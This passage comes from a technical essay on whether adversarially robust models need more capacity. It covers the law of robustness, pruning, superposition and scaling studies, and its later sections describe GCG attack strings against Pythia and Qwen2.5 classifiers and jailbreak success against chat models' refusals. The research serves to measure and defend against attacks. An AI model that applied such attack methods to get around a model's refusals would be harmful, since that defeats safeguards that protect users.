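ImageNet has 14 million photographs of about 200,000 numbers each. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension roughly a hundred times smaller than that, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters for a robust model. The robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they suggest that the lack of robust ImageNet models may simply be due to networks being too small. The estimate depends heavily on the chosen dimension. They also cite a dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, and multiplying that by 14 million gives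 560 million parameters, a size that researchers had already reached. They warn that such dimension estimates may not suit the theorem, since data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

There are other mismatches between the theorem and the experiment. Nobody knows the noise level of these datasets, so Bubeck and Sellke use the ordinary error rate of good models as a stand-in, which is a couple of per cent for MNIST. The theorem concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiment measured robust accuracy on new pictures. The theorem also uses the straight-line length of a change to a picture, while the experiment limited the change at each pixel.

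The predictions also assume that the constant in front of √(nd/p) is about 1. Peter gives a version with explicit constants, in which the floor includes a factor of 1/512. For the CIFAR-sized example with 50,000 parameters, the guaranteed floor on L is at most 0.055, although any function that separates two typical points already needs an L of 1.4. The floor would exceed 1.4 only for models with fewer than about 75 parameters, which could not fit 50,000 random labels anyway. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true floor may be much higher. The theorem establishes how the floor scales with n, d and p, but not a parameter count for MNIST or ImageNet.

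### Distilled, pruned and quantized networks

Bubeck and Sellke show that distilling a large smooth network into a small one does not get around the law, because the bound applies to every function the small network can represent, including any it could learn from the large one. They also cover a more permissive case, in which the small network consists of s weights chosen, possibly using the data, from the large network's p weights. The quantity p log A in the exact bound, where A depends on the size of the weights and the accuracy of the fit, then becomes s log(pA).

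Suppose log A is 20. Choosing the s weights from a network of a billion weights lowers the floor on L by about 30% compared with a fixed network of s weights. Halving the floor would require choosing them from a network of about 10²⁶ weights. Distillation therefore avoids the law's bound only if the teacher is exponentially large. The same calculation applies to pruning. Peter mentions a refinement by Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) that adds to the parameter count the information about the data contained in the choice of surviving weights.

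Distillation can still help in two ways consistent with the law. If ordinary training leaves a small network far above its floor, distilling from a teacher may bring it closer. A student that imitates a teacher's smooth outputs instead of the original noisy labels may also never fit the noise, in which case the law does not constrain it.

The counting argument also suggests what fewer bits per weight might cost. The following is an illustration, not a published result. A network with p weights of b bits each has at most 2ᵇᵖ settings, so log N is at most bp ln 2 and the floor becomes

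$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{b\,p\ln 2}}$$

Reducing the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts log N to a quarter, which doubles the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the CIFAR-sized example with 1.5 million weights, the bound rises from about 3 to about 6.

This does not predict that quantization doubles the steepness of any real model. If a 16-bit network has an L of 40, a 4-bit copy can have the same L, or a smaller one, without coming near its floor. The formula counts every pattern of bits a network could store, and trained networks seem to use little of that freedom. If we instead scale the parameter count by 0.923, the factor Frantar and colleagues measured for 4-bit weights, the floor rises by only 4%.

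### Other data, losses and outputs

Real pictures may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. Their floor is of order ε√(n/p), without the factor d, which came from isoperimetry. For the CIFAR-sized example, the number of parameters at which the floor stops mattering drops from 154 million to 50,000. They conclude that on the order of n parameters may be enough, and point out that researchers had robustly fitted ImageNet with 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters, far fewer than Bubeck and Sellke's estimate of 10¹⁰.

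Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size. When many points are packed into a small space, some with opposite labels are close together, and no model can separate them smoothly, whatever its capacity. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound has no practical effect. With 60,000 examples in 10 dimensions, it is about 3.

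The original proof uses squared error, though Bubeck and Sellke sketch an extension to other losses. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, prove the law for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Their version also covers models with several outputs, but the general bound weakens in proportion to the number of outputs. For squared error, Peter gives a bound that weakens only in proportion to the square root of that number.

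A classifier that outputs only a label has no finite Lipschitz constant, since its output jumps at the boundary between classes. Using the constant of the underlying scores doesn't help much, because dividing every score by ten also divides the constant by ten but changes no label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. This measure also avoids a weakness of the Lipschitz constant, which reflects only the steepest spot. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with a tiny average slope as long as it is very steep somewhere.

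For a finite set of classifiers whose number has logarithm p, with p at least n, von Berg and colleagues prove that any classifier which fits its training data better than the best of them can do on new data has an average distance S of at most about

$$S \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

apart from constants and a small term that shrinks with d. They again assume isoperimetry, along with some regularity of the regions that the classifier assigns to each label. The result covers quantized networks, which form a finite set without any need for a grid. They also consider it well suited to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because the attention step in a transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant in general.

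Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, and widths from 128 to 2,048, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They required each network to reach 99% training accuracy, but the narrowest eight-layer network failed to do so on CIFAR-10. To estimate the distance to the decision boundary, they enlarged the permitted perturbation step by step until an attack changed the label. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off.

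The growth fits the law but barely tests it, because the law limits the best possible network of each size, and training may not have produced that network. The levelling off is harder to attribute to the number of parameters, because the widest eight-layer network has about 36 million weights, well short of the 154 million at which the law would stop limiting it. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks approached the stability of the best classifier their architecture allows. In another test, on artificial Gaussian data, distance rose with width only when the variance was small. At larger variances, where isoperimetry is weaker, the widest networks had smaller distances than narrower ones.

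None of this shows how a model performs under attack on new data. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between their law and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by showing that a model which fits noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data. For example, if the noise level is 0.04, the model fits its training data perfectly and no permitted change to the input moves its output by more than 0.1, the gap in squared error is at least 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The paper uses this gap to derive a lower bound on L, which is again of order n^(1/d) for all smooth functions together. Among functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on the size of the permitted change. But the number of parameters does not enter the bound directly, so the bound yields no capacity requirement.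 The exponential bounds of Li and colleagues do concern parameters and new data, but only for worst-case tasks.

Peter extends the law to log-concave inputs, a broad class of single-peaked distributions that includes some with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The floor has the same form, with a small loss that grows with log d, but the theorem holds only while the model's complexity, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n. It can therefore rule out smooth fits only by models up to that size, so when d is large it no longer implies that a smooth fit needs nd parameters. Peter proves that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Another extension allows each input to depend on the one before it, as in a Markov chain, but it requires complexity below about n/2,700, so it doesn't cover models with more parameters than training examples.

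### Where the law applies

The law applies only when the labels are noisy. If the picture fully determines its label, a small class of models might contain a smooth function that is always right. Yang and colleagues showed that a smooth classifier exists whenever the classes are well separated, but the law does not determine whether a small network can represent it.

The law requires fewer parameters when the labels are less noisy. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If that share of two-class labels were flipped at random, σ² would be 0.13, and a perfect fit would need about an eighth of the parameters that pure noise requires for the same L. In the CIFAR-sized example, that is about 20 million parameters instead of 154 million.

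A model can also avoid the bound by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in which early stopping improved robustness. In that case, a small network could be both smooth and accurate, with errors mainly on mislabelled examples.

It is unclear whether language models fit the noise in their training data. Das and colleagues doubt that today's large models, trained on huge amounts of text that varies in quality, reach the near-zero training error that the theory assumes. Von Berg and colleagues reply in effect that these models still have enough capacity to reach it, but a model can have that capacity without using it. A model is more likely to fit every label, including the noisy ones, when it is fine-tuned on a small set of harmful and harmless prompts.

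Even there, the law gives no usable number, because nobody knows what value to use for d. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 labelled prompts. If 3,000 numbers represent each prompt, nd is 30 million, about a hundredth of the number of parameters in Llama-3.2-3B. If 3,000 numbers instead represent each of 100 tokens in a prompt, nd is 3 billion, about as many as the model has.

Smoothness is also a poor description of robust refusal, because it constrains the output only over short distances. A jailbreak may surround a request with several paragraphs of new text, which moves the input so far that a small L no longer guarantees a similar reply. A harmful request and a harmless one can also differ by a single word. A model that refuses only the harmful one must change its answer sharply over that short distance, so accurate refusal may require a larger L in some places.

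## Image classifiers trained for robustness at different sizes, then compressed

The belief that real networks run short of capacity when trained to be robust comes largely from an experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network that had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in its third. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image.) They kept doubling these numbers. At each size they trained one network on ordinary digits, one on digits altered by a one-step attack, and one on digits altered by a multi-step attack.

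Both attacks use the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error. The one-step attack changes the image once, by a large amount, while the multi-step attack makes many small changes and recomputes the gradient each time, so it finds more damaging changes. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even small networks learned to classify ordinary digits. Training against the one-step attack did not protect networks from the multi-step one, because they adapted only to the narrow set of changes a single step produces. Training against the multi-step attack worked for the larger networks, but the small ones gave every digit the same label. Going by the layer sizes, the smallest network has about 13,000 weights, and each doubling of width roughly quadruples that number. The jump in robust accuracy at about 200,000 weights therefore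 occurs in a network four times as wide as the smallest.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard network with one ten times as wide. The wide network labelled 95.2% of ordinary pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version labelled 45.8% correctly under a 20-step attack. On both datasets, the error on attacked pictures fell as the networks grew.

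Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs significantly more capacity than ordinary classification, and that small networks collapse because they have too little of it. But the collapse could also mean that training got stuck. An adversary can't exploit a network that gives every digit image the same scores. If a half-learned rule does worse under attack than this constant answer, training may settle on the constant answer even though better weights exist.

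### Larger networks without adversarial training

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) concluded in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* that extra capacity gives no "real robustness". They trained a network with four convolutional layers at increasing widths on ordinary pictures, then attacked each version only on the pictures it had labelled correctly. Wider networks withstood the one-step and multi-step attacks more often, but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a harmful change by minimising a different measure of error.

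Their explanation is that gradients shrank as the networks grew. When the gradient is tiny, an attack that follows it can miss small changes to the image that would cause a misclassification. A wide network can then look robust only because the attack missed them.

This is a good reason to distrust weak attacks, but it doesn't refute Mądry and colleagues, because Sun and colleagues didn't train any networks against an adversary. The Carlini–Wagner attack also usually looks for the smallest change that fools the network, without a fixed limit on its size, so it can often succeed against a network that is robust within a given limit. Mądry and colleagues had tested their large adversarially trained networks with the Carlini–Wagner error measure, keeping changes within the usual limits. Accuracy was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than under comparable runs of their own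 attack. They report these figures only for large networks, which doesn't show how the effect of size depends on the attack.

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, tried to replicate the original finding with 26 small networks of roughly 10,000 to a million parameters. Borji trained each network five times on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of clothing pictures. Larger networks generally scored higher until the gains levelled off, though some did worse than smaller ones. The main score was an average of ordinary and robust accuracy, so it would rise with size even if only ordinary accuracy improved. When Borji divided each network's score by its ordinary accuracy, the trend was weaker. The networks had only ordinary training, so the study doesn't replicate the collapse of small networks under adversarial training.

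In a broader comparison, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 released vision models against attacks that visibly change a picture, such as coloured masks, blur or a change of artistic style. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Attack success fell by about 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images. These two estimates partly measure the same effect, because the larger models tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59).

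These models also differ in architecture and training method, and some exceptions to the trend are large. Swin-L, trained on only about 1.2 million images, was about as robust as some models trained on billions. Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50, an older network, with masks over half of its training pictures. It became substantially more robust to such masks without any additional weights. The improvement extended to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours, so the network had learned a narrower ability than people have. Human participants recognised more than 93% of the masked pictures at every difficulty level.

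### Trading size against data and computation

Researchers who train networks against an adversary usually compare them on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 on the change at each pixel and a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on size and data in this setting. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million artificial pictures. The pictures came from image generators and had seven levels of quality, which gave 233 combinations of network and dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula

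$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is an error that mixes ordinary and attacked pictures, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants, except that B and E depend on the quality of the pictures.

Training takes roughly 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for language models trained without an adversary is 6 × N × D, with D counted in tokens. The figure is higher here partly because ten attack steps accompany every update, and partly because image networks reuse each weight at many positions in a picture.

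Because the cost depends on the product of N and D, a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger network and more pictures. The error is lowest where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, shifting a little computation from size to data reduces the error from limited data by exactly as much as it increases the error from limited size. With good artificial pictures, the fit implies that the best N grows as the budget to the power 0.48 and the best D as the budget to the power 0.52. A tenfold budget needs about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many pictures. The formula also implies that, at the best allocation, limited size accounts for about 48% of the error that scaling could still remove, and limited data for the other 52%.

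The best split between network size and data depends on image quality. With the worst images, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data, compared with 0.56 and 0.43 for good ones. Extra images help less when they are poor, so more of the compute budget should go into a larger network.

By this standard, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time were too large for the computation spent on them. One earlier record holder, with 267 million parameters, had reached 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same training budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. They then used a larger budget and 500 million images to train a much bigger network, which reached 73.71% robust accuracy, the record in 2024, and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison between the first two networks is therefore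 not enough to show that robustness needs less capacity.

Developers who want a small network can partly make up for its size by training it longer. According to the fit, a network half the best size for a given compute budget needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same error. But even with unlimited data, the error cannot fall below E + A/Nᵅ, so the formula gives a minimum size for every level of robustness. That minimum applies to this training method and these architectures, and a better method could lower it.

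The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect training images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their own record.

People also fall short of 100% accuracy on this test. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the team's best network. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had erased the object or made it look like another class. Assuming people would label every other test picture correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Excluding the invalid pictures, accuracy is 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for people. Three team members are a small sample, and the attack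 was designed to fool the network, not people. Still, the result suggests that part of the apparent shortfall in robustness comes from pictures that no longer match their labels, which no amount of capacity would fix.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives capacity a smaller role. It tests networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so a large enough margin between the top two scores proves that no permitted change to the image can alter the label. These networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but did much worse on new ones. Doubling the number of training images while holding total computation constant raised provable accuracy on new images by about 5 points, a larger gain than extra computation alone produced.

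An analysis of the pictures suggests why more data might be necessary. Removing the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures vary most leaves only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network can still classify new pictures from that remainder with about 85% accuracy. These faint signals are fragile, like the extra number in Nakkiran's second task, so a robust network has to rely on stronger patterns. An ordinary network using only the 16 strongest patterns labels about 43% of new pictures correctly.

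The paper concludes that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but predicts that larger models will help once there is much more data. This is compatible with the fit by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose smallest dataset was a hundred times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Data is the main limit with 50,000 real images, while model size and data matter about equally with millions of artificial ones.

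Neither study measures how much *extra* capacity robustness needs. Measuring that would require fitting the same curve to ordinary training and comparing the model sizes needed for equal accuracy. The best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%, so the robust task is clearly harder for existing methods, but that difference also reflects greater needs for data and computation.

### Small robust networks cut from large ones

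Pruning can test the claim about representation. If pruning a larger network produces a small robust one, but a network of the same shape does not become robust when trained from scratch, then there are weights that make a network of that size robust, and training from scratch did not find them.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, compared networks of different sizes on MNIST. After ordinary training, the smallest network scored 98.25% on unaltered digits and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, it scored 11.35% on both, which is what a network would score by answering "one" every time, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones.

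They then trained a network four times as wide to withstand attacks, pruning it during training. Their method alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the weights to reduce the error on attacked digits and to bring the network closer to a version with many filters set to zero. The second recomputes that version from the current weights. Because this removes whole filters, the result is an ordinary small network rather than a large one with individual weights set to zero. At the size that had failed before, the pruned network scored 96.22% on ordinary digits and 89.41% under attack.

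| How the small MNIST network got its weights | Ordinary digits | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch | 98.25% | 0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Pruned from a network four times as wide | 96.22% | 89.41% |

Unless a stronger attack would break the pruned network, this result refutes the claim about representation for this size and task, because the small network can represent a robust classifier even though adversarial training from scratch doesn't find it. The collapse that Mądry and colleagues observed was therefore probably a failure of training, at least at sizes like this one. Robustness lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by about two points, so the small network may not be able to reach its best accuracy and its best robustness at the same time.

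The reason starting large helps is less clear. Ye and colleagues found that small networks failed to become both accurate and robust even when given starting weights inherited from the large network, so a lucky set of starting weights does not seem to explain the benefit. The small network seems to need the extra filters during training, even though it can do without them afterwards. To get the best small network, Ye and colleagues recommend pruning one eight times as wide.

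On CIFAR-10, a harder case, the difference between pruning and training from scratch depends on how small the network is. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) pruned VGG-16, a common image network. They gave each connection an importance score, adjusted the scores to keep the error on attacked pictures low, deleted the lowest-scoring connections and trained the rest further. The full network scored 82.7% on ordinary pictures and 51.9% under attack. Each cell in the table gives ordinary accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

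| Connections removed | Trained from scratch | Smallest weights deleted | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7% / 45.6% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
| 95% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
| 99% | 34.4% / 24.6% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

At 90% pruning, a network trained from scratch has about four points less robust accuracy than one pruned with HYDRA. At 99%, the gap is 17 points, and the network trained from scratch also loses more than half of its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Someone who looked only at networks trained from scratch would greatly overestimate the capacity needed for this level of robustness.

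The two pruning methods keep the same number of connections, but at 99% pruning their robust accuracy differs by 7.6 points, so some of the damage depends on which connections are removed rather than how many. The search for which connections to keep can also fail. When Sehwag and colleagues initialized the importance scores randomly instead of in proportion to the existing weights, the results at 90% and 95% pruning were about as poor as training from scratch.

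HYDRA removes individual connections scattered through the network, whereas Ye and colleagues removed whole filters. As in the law of robustness, the choice of which connections to keep adds some capacity, about 8 bits per kept connection if one in a hundred is kept. HYDRA is therefore weaker evidence than Ye and colleagues' work about what a compact network can do.

Pruning 99% of the connections still cut robust accuracy by about a fifth and ordinary accuracy by about a ninth, although the losses in percentage points were similar (10.2 and 9.5). With an older training method, the full network scored 44.2% under attack, compared with 45.1% after pruning 90% of its connections and 44.7% after pruning 95%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 79.4% to 76.6% and 74.0%, respectively. Robust accuracy dropped clearly only at 99% pruning, to 37.9%. A network can thus be much larger than its robustness requires,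 so the size of published robust networks is a poor guide to the minimum size needed.

Sehwag and colleagues also found some highly robust sub-networks inside networks that were not robust. They took networks without the relevant robust training and searched for connections to delete, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. These sub-networks were more robust than the larger networks that contained them, so the larger networks already had enough capacity for robust classification, but used it for something else after ordinary training.

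According to the 2023 review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, compression that ignores robustness may reduce it, while methods that account for robustness can preserve accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs. One method it covers combines pruning, quantization and adversarial training. A small student network distilled from a robust teacher could provide the same kind of evidence as a pruned network.

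The pruned networks show that robustness needs less capacity than training from scratch suggests, but it may still need more than the plain task. On MNIST, the smallest network learned the plain task with ordinary training, whereas the robust version required a wider network at some stage. A developer without enough memory to train the wider network would still be limited by capacity, even though the finished network is small.

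### Features that share too few dimensions

One explanation for why some networks are not robust is that they represent more features than they have dimensions. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature, such as "has wheels" or "is furry", as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A space with 20 dimensions fits only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store 100 features there by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. When one feature is active, those that overlap with it then appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an adversary can alter an input to shift many overlapping features in a harmful combination.

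Suppose 99 other features each overlap by 0.1 with the one that decides the label, and an adversary may change every feature by 0.1. Without overlap, the deciding feature would shift by 0.1. With overlap, it can shift by

$$0.1 + 99 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.09$$

which is almost eleven times as much. As in Nakkiran's task with 40,000 weak signals, many small changes add up.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features were active, since rarely active features interfere less when packed together. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The best network for this task uses superposition even with unlimited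 data, so more data alone need not remove the weakness. This distinguishes superposition from explanations that blame a shortage of examples.

If interference is the problem, a network can reduce it by representing fewer features or using more dimensions. A layer of 20 units would have to grow fivefold to give each of 100 features its own dimension, and the connections between two such layers would grow 25-fold. That would explain why robustness requires capacity, and why a network that cannot grow loses ordinary accuracy when it becomes robust. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks, and noted that other theories explain the same attacks without superposition.

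Three years later, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made the stronger argument that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Training these networks against attacks reduced superposition. Interference between features was about twice as strong in the non-robust networks as in the robust ones.

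The amount of superposition (features per dimension) did not fully explain robustness, since many adversarially trained networks were more robust than it would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable to attack than others. If so, a network could become more robust without extra dimensions, provided training found a less vulnerable arrangement.

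Nobody can directly count the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time. They applied them to versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, given different strengths of adversarial training. The activations of the more robust versions were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked pictures also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the network's last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

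Ease of reconstruction measures superposition only indirectly, because activations that vary in only a few directions are also easier to reconstruct, and squeezing features into fewer directions increases interference. Gorton and Lewis knew of no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness, so their ResNet-18 results show only how adversarial training affects ease of reconstruction.

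Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer to such an intervention in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by narrowing one layer of a classifier. They began with an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could check whether a change to the input had altered the true answer. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When they kept the layer's width fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

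The theory also predicts which change works best. Let w be the direction that the network associates with a class, and W the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer. To move an input from class j to class k, the most efficient change is

$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

so the adversary alters each piece of evidence in proportion to how far its direction points from j towards k. Evidence for unrelated classes gets altered too, because its directions overlap with those of j and k. The changes that a multi-step attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match and random changes score about 0.

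Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and trained them on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. They compared each successful attack's effect on uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

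These correlations measure how well interference explains the successful attacks, not how many attacks succeed. Attacks still worked on the networks with ten dimensions for ten classes, where interference explained little. So interference at the last layer can't fully explain why real networks are vulnerable, though features may also overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

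Their last experiment distinguishes the dimensions a network has from those it uses. They trained vision transformers without a narrow layer, so that 384 dimensions were available for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the strength of weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. Under weak decay, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Under strong decay, only six did, and the correlation with the predicted interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Widening such a network would do little to reduce interference if training still confined its features to the same few dimensions.

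## Language models given the same training at different sizes

Few families of language models differ only in size, but the ten Pythia research models come close. Their developers trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens of text, at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used Pythia to test whether larger models resist attacks better. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They estimate that its smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on 10.5 trillion, so its training is less uniform than Pythia's.

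### Text classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues turned each model into a classifier by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, and fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of one task. The Pythia classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Two of the six tasks are recognising spam and deciding whether an IMDB film review is positive. Another two are artificial tasks, checking whether two passwords match and judging which of two words is longer. In the last two, the classifier compares two conversations with a chatbot, picking the one where the chatbot is more helpful in one task and more harmless in the other.

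The table gives the lowest accuracy they recorded for the smallest and largest classifiers on unaltered text.

| Task | Pythia, 7.6 million | Pythia, 11.6 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Matching passwords | 99.5% | 99.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Longer word | 87.6% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |
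| More helpful chatbot | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| More harmless chatbot | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |

The smallest Pythia classifier does about as well on the spam and password tasks as one with 1,500 times as many parameters, so these tasks need little capacity. If only the large classifiers withstood attacks, that would probably mean robustness needs more capacity than the tasks themselves.

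The adversary in these experiments adds a short string of tokens to the text to change the classifier's answer without changing the correct answer. The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so a weak classifier's ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

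Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference to robustness on the word-length task, even though the largest classifier was over eight points more accurate than the smallest on unaltered text. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

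The trend was steadier for refusal. Howe and colleagues gave the chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful requests, first plain and then with an attack string. The smallest model refused only 55.6% of the plain requests, while the largest refused 98.1%. Among the requests that each model had refused when plain, the attack succeeded less often on larger models. The smallest model was worse both at refusing plain requests and at resisting the attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate robustness. Howe and colleagues think the trend appears because these chat models, unlike the classifiers, have had safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it.

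### Training the classifiers against attacks

They tested that idea by training Pythia classifiers of every size, and Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 7 billion parameters, to resist attacks. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They gave smaller classifiers more rounds so that the computation used at each size was roughly similar. The smallest Pythia classifier got 60 rounds, which produced 12,000 attacked texts, while the largest got five rounds, which produced 1,000.

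On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With further rounds on the spam task, it fell below 5% for Pythia classifiers of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or rose. The classifiers also remained robust when the attack ran for twice as many steps as in training.

A network with 7.6 million parameters can therefore both recognise spam and resist this kind of attack. For this task and attack, that is strong evidence against the claim about representation. The smallest classifier was not robust after ordinary fine-tuning but became robust at the same size after a different kind of training, as the second claim predicts.

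Larger classifiers needed fewer attacked texts to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. The computation needed to train on one text grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large that needs half as many texts still uses five times the computation. Classifiers that started out more robust kept their lead, but all sizes improved at similar rates, so larger ones gained no extra advantage from the training.

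Size mattered more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on attack strings at the end of a text, then tested them with strings placed 90% of the way through. Large classifiers kept most of their robustness, whereas small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered, since the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier was robust to the new position on spam but not on harmlessness. When the string came at the start of the text, no classifier was reliably robust, whatever its size.

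The small classifiers may have learned a simple rule, such as to distrust odd text at the end. Consistent with this explanation, training on strings of random tokens lowered GCG's success rate against small classifiers from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped large ones less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small classifiers rely on simpler signs of an attack, so even random strings help them. A small network may thus have enough capacity to resist one known attack but not attacks in general, although more varied training might also close that gap.

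### Computation for attack and defence

An attacker who keeps searching usually does better. Howe and colleagues describe the relation between an attack's success rate ρ and its computation κ with the formula

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

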